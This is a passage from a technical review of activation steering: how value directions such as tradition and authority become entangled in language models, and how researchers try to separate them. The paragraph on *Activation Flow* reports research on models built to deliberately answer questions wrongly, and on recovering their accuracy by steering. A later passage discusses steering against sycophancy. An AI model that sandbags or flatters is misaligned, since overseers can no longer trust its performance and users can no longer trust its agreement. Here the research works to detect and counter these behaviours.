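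Anyone who claims that a model's tradition and authority factors match those of humans should therefore also report φ after shuffling. A chance match is probably less of a concern for Contreras's five factors, because most questions load weakly on most of them, so shuffling would lower φ considerably.

In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, a study of how well models imitate human personalities, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) call it "both trivial and irrelevant" to judge a model's capability by a confirmatory factor analysis of its answers. They point out that good fit is hard to reach even with people. In one cross-national study they cite, the comparative fit index (CFI) for extraversion and openness was generally below 0.90. To pass, a model would have to resemble humans more closely than human populations resemble one another. They also want a measure that registers gradual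 improvement while models are still far from human, which a pass-or-fail test can't do. They prefer to compare how personality changes with age in simulated and real populations.

The objection works against treating a low CFI in a factor analysis as proof that a model lacks anything like a personality or values. It is weaker against Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, although they were not answering it. They score models on a continuous scale and use the real answers of the same 100 people as a reference point. Those answers scored 0.89, and the best model scored 0.81. Their practical reason for looking at joint structure is that a simulated sample can match the human average on every question and still give wrong results in any analysis that combines questions.

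The objection is weakest when the aim is to steer two values separately. Comparing a one-factor with a two-factor model on the same answers tests whether two scores measure the same thing. This comparison can be useful even if the language model doesn't resemble a human and neither factor model fits perfectly.

### Moral, grammatical and economic value

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) ran the most thorough test of crossed questions on language models. They tested whether models keep moral goodness apart from correct grammar and from price, three kinds of value that people hardly connect. They define "value entanglement" as a link, in a model's ratings or activations, between kinds of value that people keep distinct.

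The researchers began with 17 sentences about actions ranging from donating a kidney to planning an attack on a crowd. They rewrote each with four levels of grammatical error, which gave 68 sentences in which morality and grammar varied independently. A second set of 68 paired the same actions with background objects at four price levels. For example, the nurse at the kidney donation might wear a $25 Casio or a Patek Philippe. One group of people rated the first set for morality and another rated it for grammar. The two groups' average ratings correlated at only 0.05, so people could separate morality from grammar.

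Many models' ratings mixed the two values. In Qwen2.5 7B, ratings of morality and grammar correlated at 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, it gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a grammatically flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, which people had rated 8.22. Its price ratings correlated more strongly with its moral ratings, at 0.73, and in two other models this correlation was 0.89.

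| Model | Grammar ratings with people's moral ratings | Price ratings with the model's own moral ratings | Price ratings with real prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
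| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

Morality did not affect recent closed models' grammar ratings, but it still affected the price ratings of two of the smaller ones, GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The larger closed models showed neither effect. The open-weight GPT-OSS 120B also did well on both grammar and price, so good separation does not require a closed model.

Moral content changed ratings of grammar and price, but grammar and price barely affected moral ratings. Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with human moral ratings and at about 0.05 with human grammar ratings. The researchers could detect this asymmetry only because they had an independent standard for each value and could see which score was wrong.

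The last column of the table suggests that much of this is a failure to understand the question, at least for price. Gemma 3 4B's price ratings had almost nothing to do with price and were more or less a second set of moral ratings, so it is misleading to describe them as economic judgements distorted by morality. Cho and colleagues also tried a prompt that defined economic value as what the object would cost to buy, whatever its moral or emotional associations. With this prompt, the correlation with morality fell from 0.89 to 0.01 in OLMo and from 0.57 to 0.13 in Qwen2.5 72B, but rose to 0.95 in Gemma 3 4B. When models reasoned step by step first, the link between morality and grammar was no longer significant in any of the 11 models that had shown it, and the link with price remained in 4 of 19. But adding a few worked examples to the prompt made the link with grammar stronger in most models.

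Good deeds are pleasant to read about, so Cho and colleagues checked whether the models were responding to pleasantness rather than morality. They wrote morally neutral sentences that ranged in pleasantness from a warm spring day to a rotting rat. Pleasantness affected grammar ratings about half as much as morality did (an average correlation of 0.18 against 0.37). The results for price were less clear. Pleasantness had a significant effect on price in 8 of the 19 models, and in Qwen2.5 7B its effect was larger than that of morality. Unusual wording did not explain the grammar result in that model, because the correlation remained after they adjusted for how predictable each sentence was.

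The activations partly matched the ratings. The researchers computed difference-of-averages directions for morality (from 48 good and 48 bad deeds), grammar and price, and projected the test sentences onto all three. At layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B, the moral and grammatical projections correlated at 0.75, even though the sentences varied morality and grammar independently. The price projections correlated positively with the moral ones in early layers but at −0.80 in a middle layer, which is hard to reconcile with one shared direction for everything good.

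To find out when the link arises, Cho and colleagues compared three models with their base versions, from before instruction tuning. They used only activations, because base models are bad at rating scales. The correlations were present both before and after tuning. In Qwen2.5 7B, they found no significant difference between the two versions in the middle layers they compared. In Mistral Small 24B, the correlation between moral and grammatical projections differed by 1.07 between the two versions at one layer. Two correlations can't differ by more than 1 unless they have opposite signs, so tuning had reversed the relationship in that layer. Cho and colleagues suspect that the link starts with the many uses of the word "good" in ordinary text and that later training reinforces it. The correlations in the base models are consistent with the first part of that explanation, but the Mistral result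 shows that tuning can also reverse the link.

Finally, they intervened on the moral direction while the models rated grammar and price. When they intervened at the right layer, the correlation between Qwen2.5 7B's price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55. Its grammar ratings improved too, and the two other models they tested showed the same pattern. Ratings of unrelated things, such as the size of animals, did not change. This is stronger evidence than the correlations because it shows that moral information in the activations was interfering with the other judgements.

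The intervention was not ordinary ablation, however. Removing the moral component once had no reliable effect on moral ratings, so the researchers subtracted it twice:

h' = h − 2(h·u) u

This reverses the component instead of setting it to zero. If the whole moral influence on price ratings passed through that direction at that layer, reversing it should have made the model rate objects near good deeds as too cheap instead of too expensive, with no gain in accuracy. The ratings did become more accurate, which makes more sense if only part of the influence passes through that direction and the reversed part cancels the rest. If this conjecture is right, the improvement could disappear on prompts where the two parts no longer balance. The intervention also made the model's moral judgement worse. On a separate set of moral scenarios, the correlation between its ratings and human ratings fell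 from 0.92 to 0.68.

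## Finding a direction for one value when the examples mix two

The usual way to find a direction for tradition is to subtract average activations, and this goes wrong when the traditional examples are also the deferential ones. Suppose someone collects 100 texts that honour tradition and 100 that don't, and the texts divide like this:

| | Deferential to authority | Not deferential |
|---|---|---|
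| Traditional | 80 | 20 |
| Not traditional | 30 | 70 |

Suppose also that activations are additive, so that being traditional adds a vector a to some baseline and being deferential adds a vector b. The traditional texts then average the baseline plus a + 0.8b, and the others average the baseline plus 0.3b. The difference of means is

v = (a + 0.8b) − 0.3b = a + 0.5b

Every unit of steering toward tradition adds half a unit of deference. Collecting more texts of the same kind doesn't help, because the 0.5 comes from the proportions in the texts, not from noise. The problem would also be easy to miss in a casual check, because the cosine between v and a is 0.89 if a and b are perpendicular and equally long.

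### Comparing like with like

The researcher can cancel out deference by comparing traditional with non-traditional texts separately within the deferential texts and within the non-deferential ones. In each comparison, the deference component b is in both averages or in neither, so the difference is a, the tradition component. Making all four combinations equally common has the same effect, because half of the traditional texts and half of the non-traditional texts are then deferential, and 0.5b − 0.5b is zero.

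Cutting each group in the table to 20 makes the groups equal but leaves only 80 of the 200 texts, and the estimated direction has 2.5 times the variance of the plain difference of means. Taking the difference of means within each level of deference and averaging the two results uses all 200 texts, and the variance is only about 1.4 times as high as that of the plain difference. Writing more texts for the small groups is better than either method.

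If there are no texts that are traditional but not deferential, the non-deferential texts offer nothing to compare. The deferential texts still give a, provided that activations are additive. If the 30 texts that are deferential but not traditional are missing too, every traditional text is deferential and no other text is. The data then contain only the sum a + b, and no calculation can separate a from b.

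Additivity can also fail. Texts that are both traditional and deferential may add a further vector c, perhaps because honouring one's ancestors by obeying one's elders is a distinct idea. Comparing traditional with non-traditional texts then gives a + c among deferential texts, a among non-deferential texts, and a + 0.5c across four equal groups. There is no longer a single tradition direction, so the researcher has to choose one. For a couple who want to keep their wedding rites without giving the priest more say, the natural choice is a, which requires traditional, non-deferential texts. Without them, the only comparison left gives a + c, and the researcher cannot tell from the data how large c is.

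Someone can write the missing texts even if they are rare on the web. The simplest format is the contrastive pair, two texts that differ only in the target value. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives an example from image generation, where an age direction computed from prompts mostly about old men also changes gender. Its remedy is to have a language model write balanced pairs of prompts that differ only in the target concept, and to average only over the tokens relevant to it.

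Balanced pairs are a good first choice for two values because they need no statistics beyond subtraction. However, the two texts in each pair must differ in only one respect. A language model that associates tradition with deference may add some deference to every traditional text it writes, so rating the finished pairs for both values is a useful check. Braun found, across 36 sets of behaviours, that steering is more reliable when the activation differences from individual pairs point in similar directions. But the differences will also agree closely if every traditional text contains the same amount of added deference, so agreement can't replace the ratings.

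### Regression on all the labels

Balancing the examples becomes impractical with many values, because twenty values that are each present or absent have over a million combinations. Joint regression avoids this by modeling each activation as a baseline plus one vector for each value present, and estimating all the vectors at once. It needs every text labeled for every value, but most combinations can be missing as long as the labels don't duplicate one another and the effects are additive.

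Zhou and Gerych (2026), in *ConceptBasis*, apply this to a model that turns images and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings, which play the role of activations here. Their estimate is

V = (YᵀY/n + λI)⁻¹ YᵀZ/n

where each row of Y holds the labels of one image, the matching row of Z holds its embedding, both have their averages subtracted, and n is the number of images. Each row of V is the direction for one concept. The term YᵀZ/n contains the same information as differences of means, and the inverse corrects it for labels that occur together. The small penalty λ keeps the estimates stable when labels are rare or strongly correlated, at the price of letting a little of the confound back in. With the value that Zhou and Gerych used, 0.01, the tradition texts above would give 0.95a + 0.02b.

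A language model labeled 18,211 training images for 256 visual properties. The overlap between directions, measured as the root mean square of their cosines, was 0.171 for differences of means and 0.111 for regression. Training small networks on top of the embeddings to push the regression directions apart lowered their overlap to 0.057. The same kind of training lowered the overlap for differences of means only to 0.124, so it mattered to start with the right directions.

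Zhou and Gerych also added together the directions for ten properties of an image and checked whether that image was among the sum's five best matches in a gallery of 278. Differences of means succeeded 57.2% of the time, regression alone 57.5%, and the full method 72.8%. Regression removed a good part of the overlap, but most of the improvement in retrieval came from reshaping the embeddings. None of these experiments steered a language model, so they are evidence about the directions but not about cross-effects on text.

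Differences of means outperformed the full method only at detecting whether a property was present. They scored a random image with the property above a random image without it 90.7% of the time, compared with 86.8% for the full method. A detector can use deference as a clue to tradition, so someone who picks a direction by its detection accuracy will tend to pick a confounded one.

Regression's main weakness is that it controls only for what somebody has labelled. If nobody labels deference, the regression returns a + 0.5b, just like the difference of means.

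### When nobody has labelled the second value

Contrastive covariance steering tries to filter out unwanted variation without a label for it. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, start from texts for the target concept and for several other concepts. They average the activations for each concept, take the average of those averages as a centre, and compute the target's displacement δ from that centre. For each concept they also compute a scatter matrix S, which records how far its activations spread from the centre in every direction. They then form

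M = S(target) − r × average S(others)

and keep the k directions in which M is largest (its leading eigenvectors). The steering vector is the part of δ that lies in those directions. The number r sets how heavily variation in the other concepts counts against a direction.

Xenos and colleagues tested filtering on examples that mixed concept with topic. They sorted the texts for ten concepts into five topic groups, then built one set with natural topic proportions and another in which about 90% of the examples came from one group. Steering was scored from 0 to 2, combining the presence of the concept with relevance and fluency. The unfiltered displacement scored 0.565 with natural proportions and 0.306 with skewed topics, where its cosine with the topic direction was 0.849. Filtering reduced that cosine to 0.071 and raised the score to 0.543, close to the 0.583 obtained by removing the known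 topic direction by hand. The filtered vector still scored about 12% lower than it had with natural proportions.

The method also beat six other steering methods on four benchmarks in each of three models. But on the benchmark with the widest range of concepts, asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.0, while filtered steering scored about 0.8.

The method suits the planted topic, because topics vary within the texts for every concept, but it may not suit deference. For example, with 20 values, 80% of the tradition texts might be deferential, along with all of the authority texts and 10% of the texts for each other value. Along the deference direction, the mean squared distance from the centre would then be 0.54 for the tradition texts but only 0.13 for the average other value. At r = 1, the method would tend to keep deference as distinctive of tradition. It would penalise deference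 only if r were above about 4.3, and a setting that high also penalises anything else that tradition shares with other values. The method is therefore attractive for removing topic, length or style, but riskier for removing a value that is correlated mainly with the target.

### Autoencoders trained on differences

The sparse autoencoders described earlier rebuild single activations. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) trains one on differences between activations instead. The method takes pairs of texts that differ in several unknown respects, subtracts one text's activation from the other's, and learns a linear code that rebuilds the difference with as few non-zero entries as possible. The subtraction removes whatever the two texts share, so the autoencoder only has to represent what changed.

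Counting nonzero entries shows how sparsity can pick out the right directions. Suppose a third of the pairs change only tradition, a third change only authority, and a third change both by varying amounts. A code with one axis for tradition and one for authority needs one, one and two entries respectively, or 1.33 on average. If the authority axis is replaced with one that combines tradition and authority, the average rises to 1.67, because a pair that changes only authority now needs both axes, the second to subtract the tradition. The two codes would tie if tradition and authority always changed by equal amounts in the joint pairs, since the second code could then describe each of those pairs with a single entry.

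Joshi and colleagues prove that, under a few assumptions, the sparsest code recovers each concept's direction, up to order and scale. Concepts must be linear in the activations, and the ones that vary must have linearly independent directions. For each concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged must together include changes to every other concept. These assumptions allow two values to be correlated, but not to change together in every pair. In the counting example, if 80% of pairs change both values and 10% change each one alone, the right code needs 1.8 entries on average and the wrong one needs 1.9. Noisy data could easily hide this difference. If the values always change together, both codes need two entries, so there is no reason to prefer either.

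In Gemma-2-2B, Joshi and colleagues measured how well the learned features correlated with the true concepts, with 1 as a perfect score. On a dataset with correlated concepts, the new method scored 0.905, a linear probe with access to labels 0.775, and a standard autoencoder trained on a large general corpus 0.576. This result is less relevant to tradition and authority than it seems, because the dataset did not include the hard case, in which most pairs change both concepts. Its two concepts were translation from English into French and from English into German, in pairs of words for occupations, and no pair involved both. (Tests that set the correlation between concepts directly are covered below, with the measurement of cross-effects.) In the smaller Pythia-70M, the new method barely beat the large pretrained autoencoder, 0.709 to 0.697. On four datasets of more realistic text, the labelled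 probe did better than the new method in both models, sometimes by a wide margin, so it makes sense to use labels if they are available.

A related method breaks an existing steering vector into components. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) match each token's activation from the positive texts with the most similar activation from the negative texts and take the difference, which gives thousands of small steering vectors instead of one average. They train an autoencoder with just 16 features on these vectors, steer the model with each feature's direction, and have a language model describe what changed. Other language models then discard directions that are irrelevant, redundant or hard to interpret. This method can separate tradition from deference only if the mix of the two varies from one small vector to the next.

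Hiramatsu and colleagues made one of their vectors by subtracting general instructions from medical questions. In one model, it split into directions for cell signalling, treatments, research findings and diseases. To measure how uniform the effects were, they steered responses to 128 instructions, had a language model name the main concept added to each, and computed the average similarity of those names. In seven of eight settings, the original vectors scored between 0.14 and 0.24, while the separated directions averaged between 0.29 and 0.55. In the eighth, the original vector did better (0.50 against 0.44) because it was already narrowly about cyberattacks. Part of the improvement came from discarding poor directions, since random small vectors also improved after the same selection, though usually by less.

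A direction can have a uniform effect and still mix two values. For example, one that raised tradition and deference together on every prompt would score very well. Dissection is most useful for finding confounds that nobody thought to label. Once someone knows that deference is in the vector, they can label it and use regression or balanced pairs to separate it from tradition.

### What the data cannot settle

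All these methods need something beyond a pile of texts, and there is a mathematical reason for that. Suppose tradition A and authority B are independent across texts and both follow a standard normal distribution. Define two other quantities:

A′ = (A + B)/√2

B′ = (A − B)/√2

A′ and B′ are also independent and standard normal. Any text that depends on A and B can be described equally well as depending on A′ and B′, so someone who sees only the texts can't tell which pair is the real one. Factor analysts call this the problem of rotation.

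Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that the problem extends beyond normal distributions. For any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density, there are infinitely many alternative sets with the same distribution in which every new factor depends on every old one. The data look identical whichever set is used, so even unlimited data would not help. They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets and found no way to pick out the good ones without labels. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method.

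Correlated factors are harder to separate because many separation methods search for factors that are statistically independent. If tradition and authority are correlated, any independent pair that such a method finds can't be those two values. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) reports that existing methods failed to separate correlated factors in a study of 4,260 models. A small number of labels was enough to realign the factors after training.

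*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) lists the kinds of added information that can help: explicit supervision, implicit supervision and inductive biases, which are built-in preferences for some solutions over others. Regression uses explicit supervision, in the form of labels for both values. Knowing that two texts differ in only a few respects is implicit supervision. The preference for sparse codes is an inductive bias, and it leads to the right answer only if the values sometimes change separately. Contrastive covariance steering uses labels for the target, but it also relies on the assumption that unwanted variation is at least as strong in the other concepts.

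Could a researcher find the right direction by trying vectors and seeing which ones steer toward tradition? That is not enough if tradition is the only thing they measure. Braun extracted vectors for the same behaviours with seven types of prompt, and the vectors pointed in different directions but performed similarly. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a reason. For small changes, the effect of a vector v on the model's output is roughly Jv, where J is a matrix of sensitivities. If some vector n satisfies Jn = 0, then

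J(v + n) = Jv

and v and v + n have the same effect. (J depends on the prompt, so n may not be harmless everywhere.) They added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for five traits, such as politeness, in two models. On average the trait scores changed by 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations, which is negligible by the usual convention.

They also compared difference-of-means vectors with vectors from principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation. The cosines between the two kinds ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their effects differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. Some of the effects may have been similar only because neither vector did much. That would be the simplest explanation when the two vectors point in largely opposite directions.

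An extra component in a steering vector for tradition is harmless if it doesn't change the output. It is dangerous if it raises authority without changing the tradition score. If a is a vector for tradition and b is such a component, a and a + 0.5b could score the same on every test of tradition, so the researcher has to measure authority as well.

### A balanced dataset does not change the model

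Balancing the examples removes a correlation from them, but not from what the model learned in training. Suppose the model reads about an old wedding rite in a text with no priest, parent or elder. If it has learned that people who care about such rites are usually deferential, it may still represent the speaker as somewhat deferential. Traditional texts might then add a + 0.3b even when nothing in them is deferential, and a perfectly balanced comparison would return that same mixture.

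Later layers may also create the link by using a itself to compute expressed authority, as in the earlier two-dimensional example. Steering along a would then raise authority even if balancing had recovered a exactly, and better examples would not fix this.

It is still worth extracting the vector from balanced texts first, because any remaining cross-effect is then easier to interpret. If authority rises under a + 0.5b, the cause could be the examples or the model. If it rises just as much under a vector from carefully balanced texts, the cause is more likely a link inside the model or a confound that the labels missed.

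## Removing the overlap between two directions

Even with good examples, the vectors for tradition and authority may point in similar directions. Researchers often adjust them until they are perpendicular. This removes the geometric overlap, but in the most direct test so far it reduced the largest effects of steering one value on another by only about a tenth.

### Projection, Gram–Schmidt and symmetric orthogonalisation

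Let a and b be vectors of length one for tradition and authority. Projection subtracts from a the part that lies along b:

a′ = a − (a·b) b

Removing b from a leaves a vector perpendicular to b. For example, if a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), their cosine is 0.6 and the result is (0.64, −0.48). The authority vector does not change.

Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation extends this to any number of vectors. It keeps the first vector, removes from each later vector its overlap with the ones already processed, and rescales each result to length one. The outcome depends on the order. With tradition at (1, 0) and authority at (0.6, 0.8), starting with tradition turns the authority vector into (0, 1), while starting with authority turns the tradition vector into (0.8, −0.6). Five vectors can be ordered in 120 ways, and the values usually give no reason to prefer one.

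Symmetric orthogonalisation avoids this choice by changing all the vectors together. With the vectors as the rows of a matrix D, and all their dot products in G = DDᵀ, the new vectors are the rows of

D′ = G^(−1/2) D

Of all sets of perpendicular unit vectors, this one is closest to the originals in total squared distance. In the example, both vectors turn by 18 degrees, to (0.95, −0.32) and (0.32, 0.95).

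### The Big Five experiment

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested whether perpendicular vectors have smaller cross-effects. They extracted a vector for each Big Five trait in two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, and compared six treatments of the five vectors:

| Condition | Treatment | Largest remaining cosine (Llama) |
|---|---|---|
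| C0 | None | above 0.5 |
| C1 | Symmetric, with a setting meant to soften it | below 0.00000001 |
| C2 | Gram–Schmidt | below 0.00000001 |
| C3 | Projection, only where a cosine exceeds 0.5 | 0.47 |
| C4 | Half of the projection, only where a cosine exceeds 0.5 | 0.53 |
| C5 | Symmetric, in full | below 0.00000001 |

They steered each trait up and down while the model answered interview questions from a personality inventory. GPT-4o-mini then rated the answers from 1 to 5 on all five traits. An effect is the average rating after steering up minus the average after steering down, so it can't exceed 4. The table gives the effect on the steered trait, followed by the largest effect on any other trait.

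| Steered trait | Llama, C0 | Llama, C5 | Ministral, C0 | Ministral, C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1; neuroticism −3.5 | 2.9; neuroticism −3.0 | 3.3; agreeableness 3.3 | 3.1; agreeableness 2.8 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9; neuroticism −2.9 | 2.9; agreeableness 2.6 | 2.2; neuroticism −2.0 | 2.4; agreeableness 2.0 |
| Extraversion | 3.0; neuroticism −3.1 | 3.0; neuroticism −2.5 | 3.1; agreeableness 3.3 | 3.3; agreeableness 3.0 |
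| Agreeableness | 3.3; conscientiousness 2.8 | 3.7; neuroticism −3.1 | 2.7; neuroticism −3.3 | 2.8; neuroticism −2.3 |
| Neuroticism | 3.1; agreeableness −3.1 | 3.2; agreeableness −3.1 | 0.7; extraversion −1.2 | 0.1; extraversion −1.1 |

Steering with perpendicular vectors still changed the other traits. On Llama, steering openness changed neuroticism more than it changed openness, both before and after orthogonalisation. The largest effect on an unsteered trait fell in seven of the ten rows, stayed the same in two and rose in one, and its average size fell from 2.85 to 2.55. With perpendicular vectors on Llama, the average effect was 3.1 on the steered trait and 2.2 on the others.

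The steering was so strong that many effects are close to the maximum of 4. A vector that pushes neuroticism less could still drive its rating to the end of the scale, so gentler steering might have shown a larger improvement.

Each average also seems to come from only eight to ten answers, because all the figures are multiples of a tenth, a ninth or an eighth. Comparing conditions C1 and C5 gives a rough idea of the noise. C1 was meant to leave some overlap but left none, so the two conditions probably used the same vectors, yet their effects on Llama differ by up to 0.25. The drop in the effect of steering openness on neuroticism, from 3.5 to 3.0, is larger than that, but the drop in its effect on openness is not. A single model judged every answer, and if it tends to rate calm people as open-minded, its scores would show cross-effects that aren't in the text.

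After Gram–Schmidt, steering Llama towards conscientiousness lowered that trait by 3.0, and steering it towards extraversion lowered extraversion by 3.1. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this to the order of the traits, but Gram–Schmidt can't reverse a vector, since it only subtracts the parts that lie along earlier ones. A likelier cause is that standard software for this calculation can return a vector with its sign flipped. Most of the extraversion vector's other effects were also reversed, as we would expect if its sign had been flipped.

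Orthogonalisation also seemed to make the writing worse. On Llama, fluency on a five-point scale fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when openness was steered up, and from 3.8 to about 2.8 when it was steered down. For extraversion, fluency fell from 4.9 to 3.8 when steering up and from 4.3 to 3.6 when steering down. Some damage is expected from the geometry of the vectors. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) report in *Activation-Space Personality Steering* that three components account for 96% of the variation among Llama's five trait vectors, so making these vectors perpendicular amplifies the remaining 4%, which may be mostly noise. But part of the loss may come from differences between the two experiments. The figures for the original vectors come from that earlier paper, which chose steering strengths that kept fluency at about 3.5 or higher. Openness also lost about as much fluency in C3, which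 removes only large overlaps, as in C5.

### Two more favourable results

Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, use a correction that doesn't depend on order either. If w lists how much of each value the user wants, the steering vector is

v = Dᵀ G⁻¹ w

The resulting vector's dot product with each original direction equals the requested amount, so a request for tradition alone gives a vector perpendicular to all the other directions. With only two values, this vector points the same way as the one from projection but is longer. In the example, it is (1, −0.75), which is the projection result (0.64, −0.48) divided by 0.64.

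Pan and colleagues steered answers to climate questions towards four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and duties to future generations. A language model then judged whether the steered or the unsteered answer emphasised each value more. The win rate is how often it picked the steered answer, so 50% means no change on average. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the overlap between directions raised the win rate on the target value from 55.2% to 56.8% and lowered it on the other values from 49.4% to 42.9%. Pan and colleagues subtract the second rate from the first, and report that this score rose from 5.9 to 14.0 points. Instructing the model to emphasise the target value scored 16.9, which was not significantly different.

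Most of that improvement came from pushing the other values below their level in the unsteered answers. This is a success if the goal is to lower those values, but 49.4% is closer than 42.9% to leaving them unchanged (although an average near 50% can hide rises in one value and falls in another). The correction can also remove the intended effect on the target value. The directions for future generations and social justice had a cosine of 0.87, and after the correction, answers steered towards future generations won 50.9% of the judge's votes on that value, down from 55.0%.

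In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) studied warmth and sycophancy, a pair much like tradition and deference. They wanted a model to be warm towards users without just agreeing with them. In Llama 2 7B Chat, steering against sycophancy lowered the share of sycophantic choices from 85% to 46%, but it also lowered the share of warm choices from 61.5% to 26.5%. Adding the ordinary warmth vector raised warmth only to 30%. When they first converted activations to coordinates in which each trait has its own axis, warmth reached 42 or 43%, with sycophancy at 51.5% either way. This is better, but warmth is still well below its unsteered level.

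It isn't clear why the new coordinates helped. One version of the method adds an amount to a trait's coordinate, then converts the coordinates back to an activation. According to the paper's equations, this adds the original trait vector to the activation, exactly as ordinary steering does. The gain could instead come from a different choice of steering strengths.

### Why perpendicular vectors still have cross-effects

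Return to a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose that the later layers compute the weight on tradition by taking the dot product of the activation with (1, 0), and the weight on authority by taking its dot product with (1, 0.5). These two readings are the gradients from the definition of independent steering. Each vector then has these effects:

| Steering vector | Change in tradition | Change in authority | Length |
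|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the original | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.64, −0.48), after removing b | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| (0.95, −0.32), after symmetric orthogonalisation | 0.95 | 0.79 | 1 |
| (1, −2) | 1 | 0 | 2.24 |

Removing b, the average difference between deferential and other texts, reduces the rise in authority for each unit of tradition from 1 to 0.63. Authority still rises because the vector is now perpendicular to b but not to (1, 0.5), the combination that the later layers respond to.

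For the same reason, steering with one of two overlapping vectors doesn't necessarily have a large effect on the other's trait. In *PERSONA*, the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" have a cosine of 0.60, yet steering with the "nervous" vector changed carelessness less than it changed nervousness.

### Solving for the vector directly

If a researcher knew the two gradients, g₁ for tradition and g₂ for authority, orthogonalising the value directions would be unnecessary. They could solve for a vector v with g₁·v = 1 and g₂·v = 0. The shortest solution has length

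1 / (‖g₁‖ sin θ)

where θ is the angle between the gradients. In the example this is 2.24, the length of (1, −2). If g₁ has length one and the cosine between the gradients is 0.9, the length is 2.3. At 0.99 it is 7.1, and at 0.999 it is 22. If the gradients are parallel, no vector works. Two values that the model computes in nearly the same way may therefore be separable in principle but need a push so large that it ruins the text.

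The exact solution is also sensitive to changes in how the later layers read authority. Suppose that on another prompt they read it through (1, 0.3) instead of (1, 0.5). The vector (1, −2) then raises authority by 0.4. If they read it through (1, 0.7), the same vector lowers authority by 0.4. The plain projection raises authority by 0.50 and 0.30 in these two cases, so it never holds authority fixed, but its effect varies much less.

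Pan and colleagues tried to estimate these gradients for their four values and failed. The linear approximation was accurate only for shifts smaller than 1% of the activation's length, while useful steering needed shifts of about 15%. The standard deviation of the estimated effects across questions was almost 12 times their average. The resulting correction amounted to raising all four values about equally. However, they measured the effects with ratings from 0 to 10, which they found too coarse to detect steering at all. Better measurement might have given usable gradients for small shifts, but would not have made the approximation accurate at 15%.

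Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *Activation Flow*, computed gradients from the model itself, without a judge. They worked with models that deliberately answer multiple-choice questions wrongly, and looked for the smallest shift in the activations that would rank the right answer first. A shift computed for one question generally didn't work on others. One shift computed for 40 questions together worked much better, especially when they used an approximate solution that kept only the five directions that affected the answers most. This version raised average accuracy on new questions from 5% to 85%. It beat the exact solution in 16 of 18 comparisons across all the training sizes they tried. They suspect that the directions they dropped are specific to the questions used to compute the shift.

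This is a problem for correlated values, because the difference between two similar readings lies in a less sensitive direction. In the two-dimensional example, keeping only the most sensitive direction gives (0.44, 0.12), which raises tradition by 0.44 and authority by 0.50. The simplification that helped the multiple-choice answers carry over to new questions would discard the direction that separates tradition from authority.

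Another way to deal with changing gradients is to take small steps and recompute the gradients after each one. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, did this for three changes of verb form, such as "run" to "running". At each step they chose the direction that changed the verb form while changing the model's other predictions as little as possible. Without this choice of direction, the same procedure typically caused 1.3 times as much unrelated change in GPT-2 Small and, at early and middle layers, 1.8 times as much in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 times as much in Qwen3-8B. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) starts from the same idea, that ordinary steering wrongly treats a shift in any direction as equally disruptive. But a verb ending is one token whose probability has an exact gradient, and there is no such formula for the weight that a page of wedding advice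 gives to the priest's wishes. A vector that minimises total change could also still change authority, if authority accounts for only a small part of the total.

### Many vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath use the matrix of sensitivities J, introduced earlier, to argue that a steering vector v is never unique. In their proof, J relates the d numbers in an activation to the logits, the model's raw scores for each possible next token. The null space of J is the set of vectors n with Jn = 0, which make no first-order difference to the logits when added to v. If J has rank r, meaning that its rows span r independent directions, the null space has d − r dimensions. So if r is smaller than d, infinitely many vectors have the same first-order effect as v. Using more prompts helps narrow down the vector only if their null spaces differ, because a direction in every null space has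 no first-order effect on the logits for any of the prompts.

The argument works only if r is smaller than d, which is not guaranteed. A language model has tens of thousands of possible tokens and only a few thousand numbers per activation, so J could have rank d, which would leave only zero in its null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath provide indirect evidence that the rank is smaller. They estimate ranks of 57 to 63 in a Llama model with 4,096 numbers per activation, and 116 to 139 in a Qwen model with 2,048, by counting the directions in which activations varied over 200 prompts. That count can't exceed 200 in any model, and it doesn't measure which directions affect the output. *FishBack* has more direct evidence from GPT-2 Small, where the next-token probabilities at a given prompt were mainly sensitive to between 2 and 17% of the dimensions. The other directions form only an approximate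 null space.

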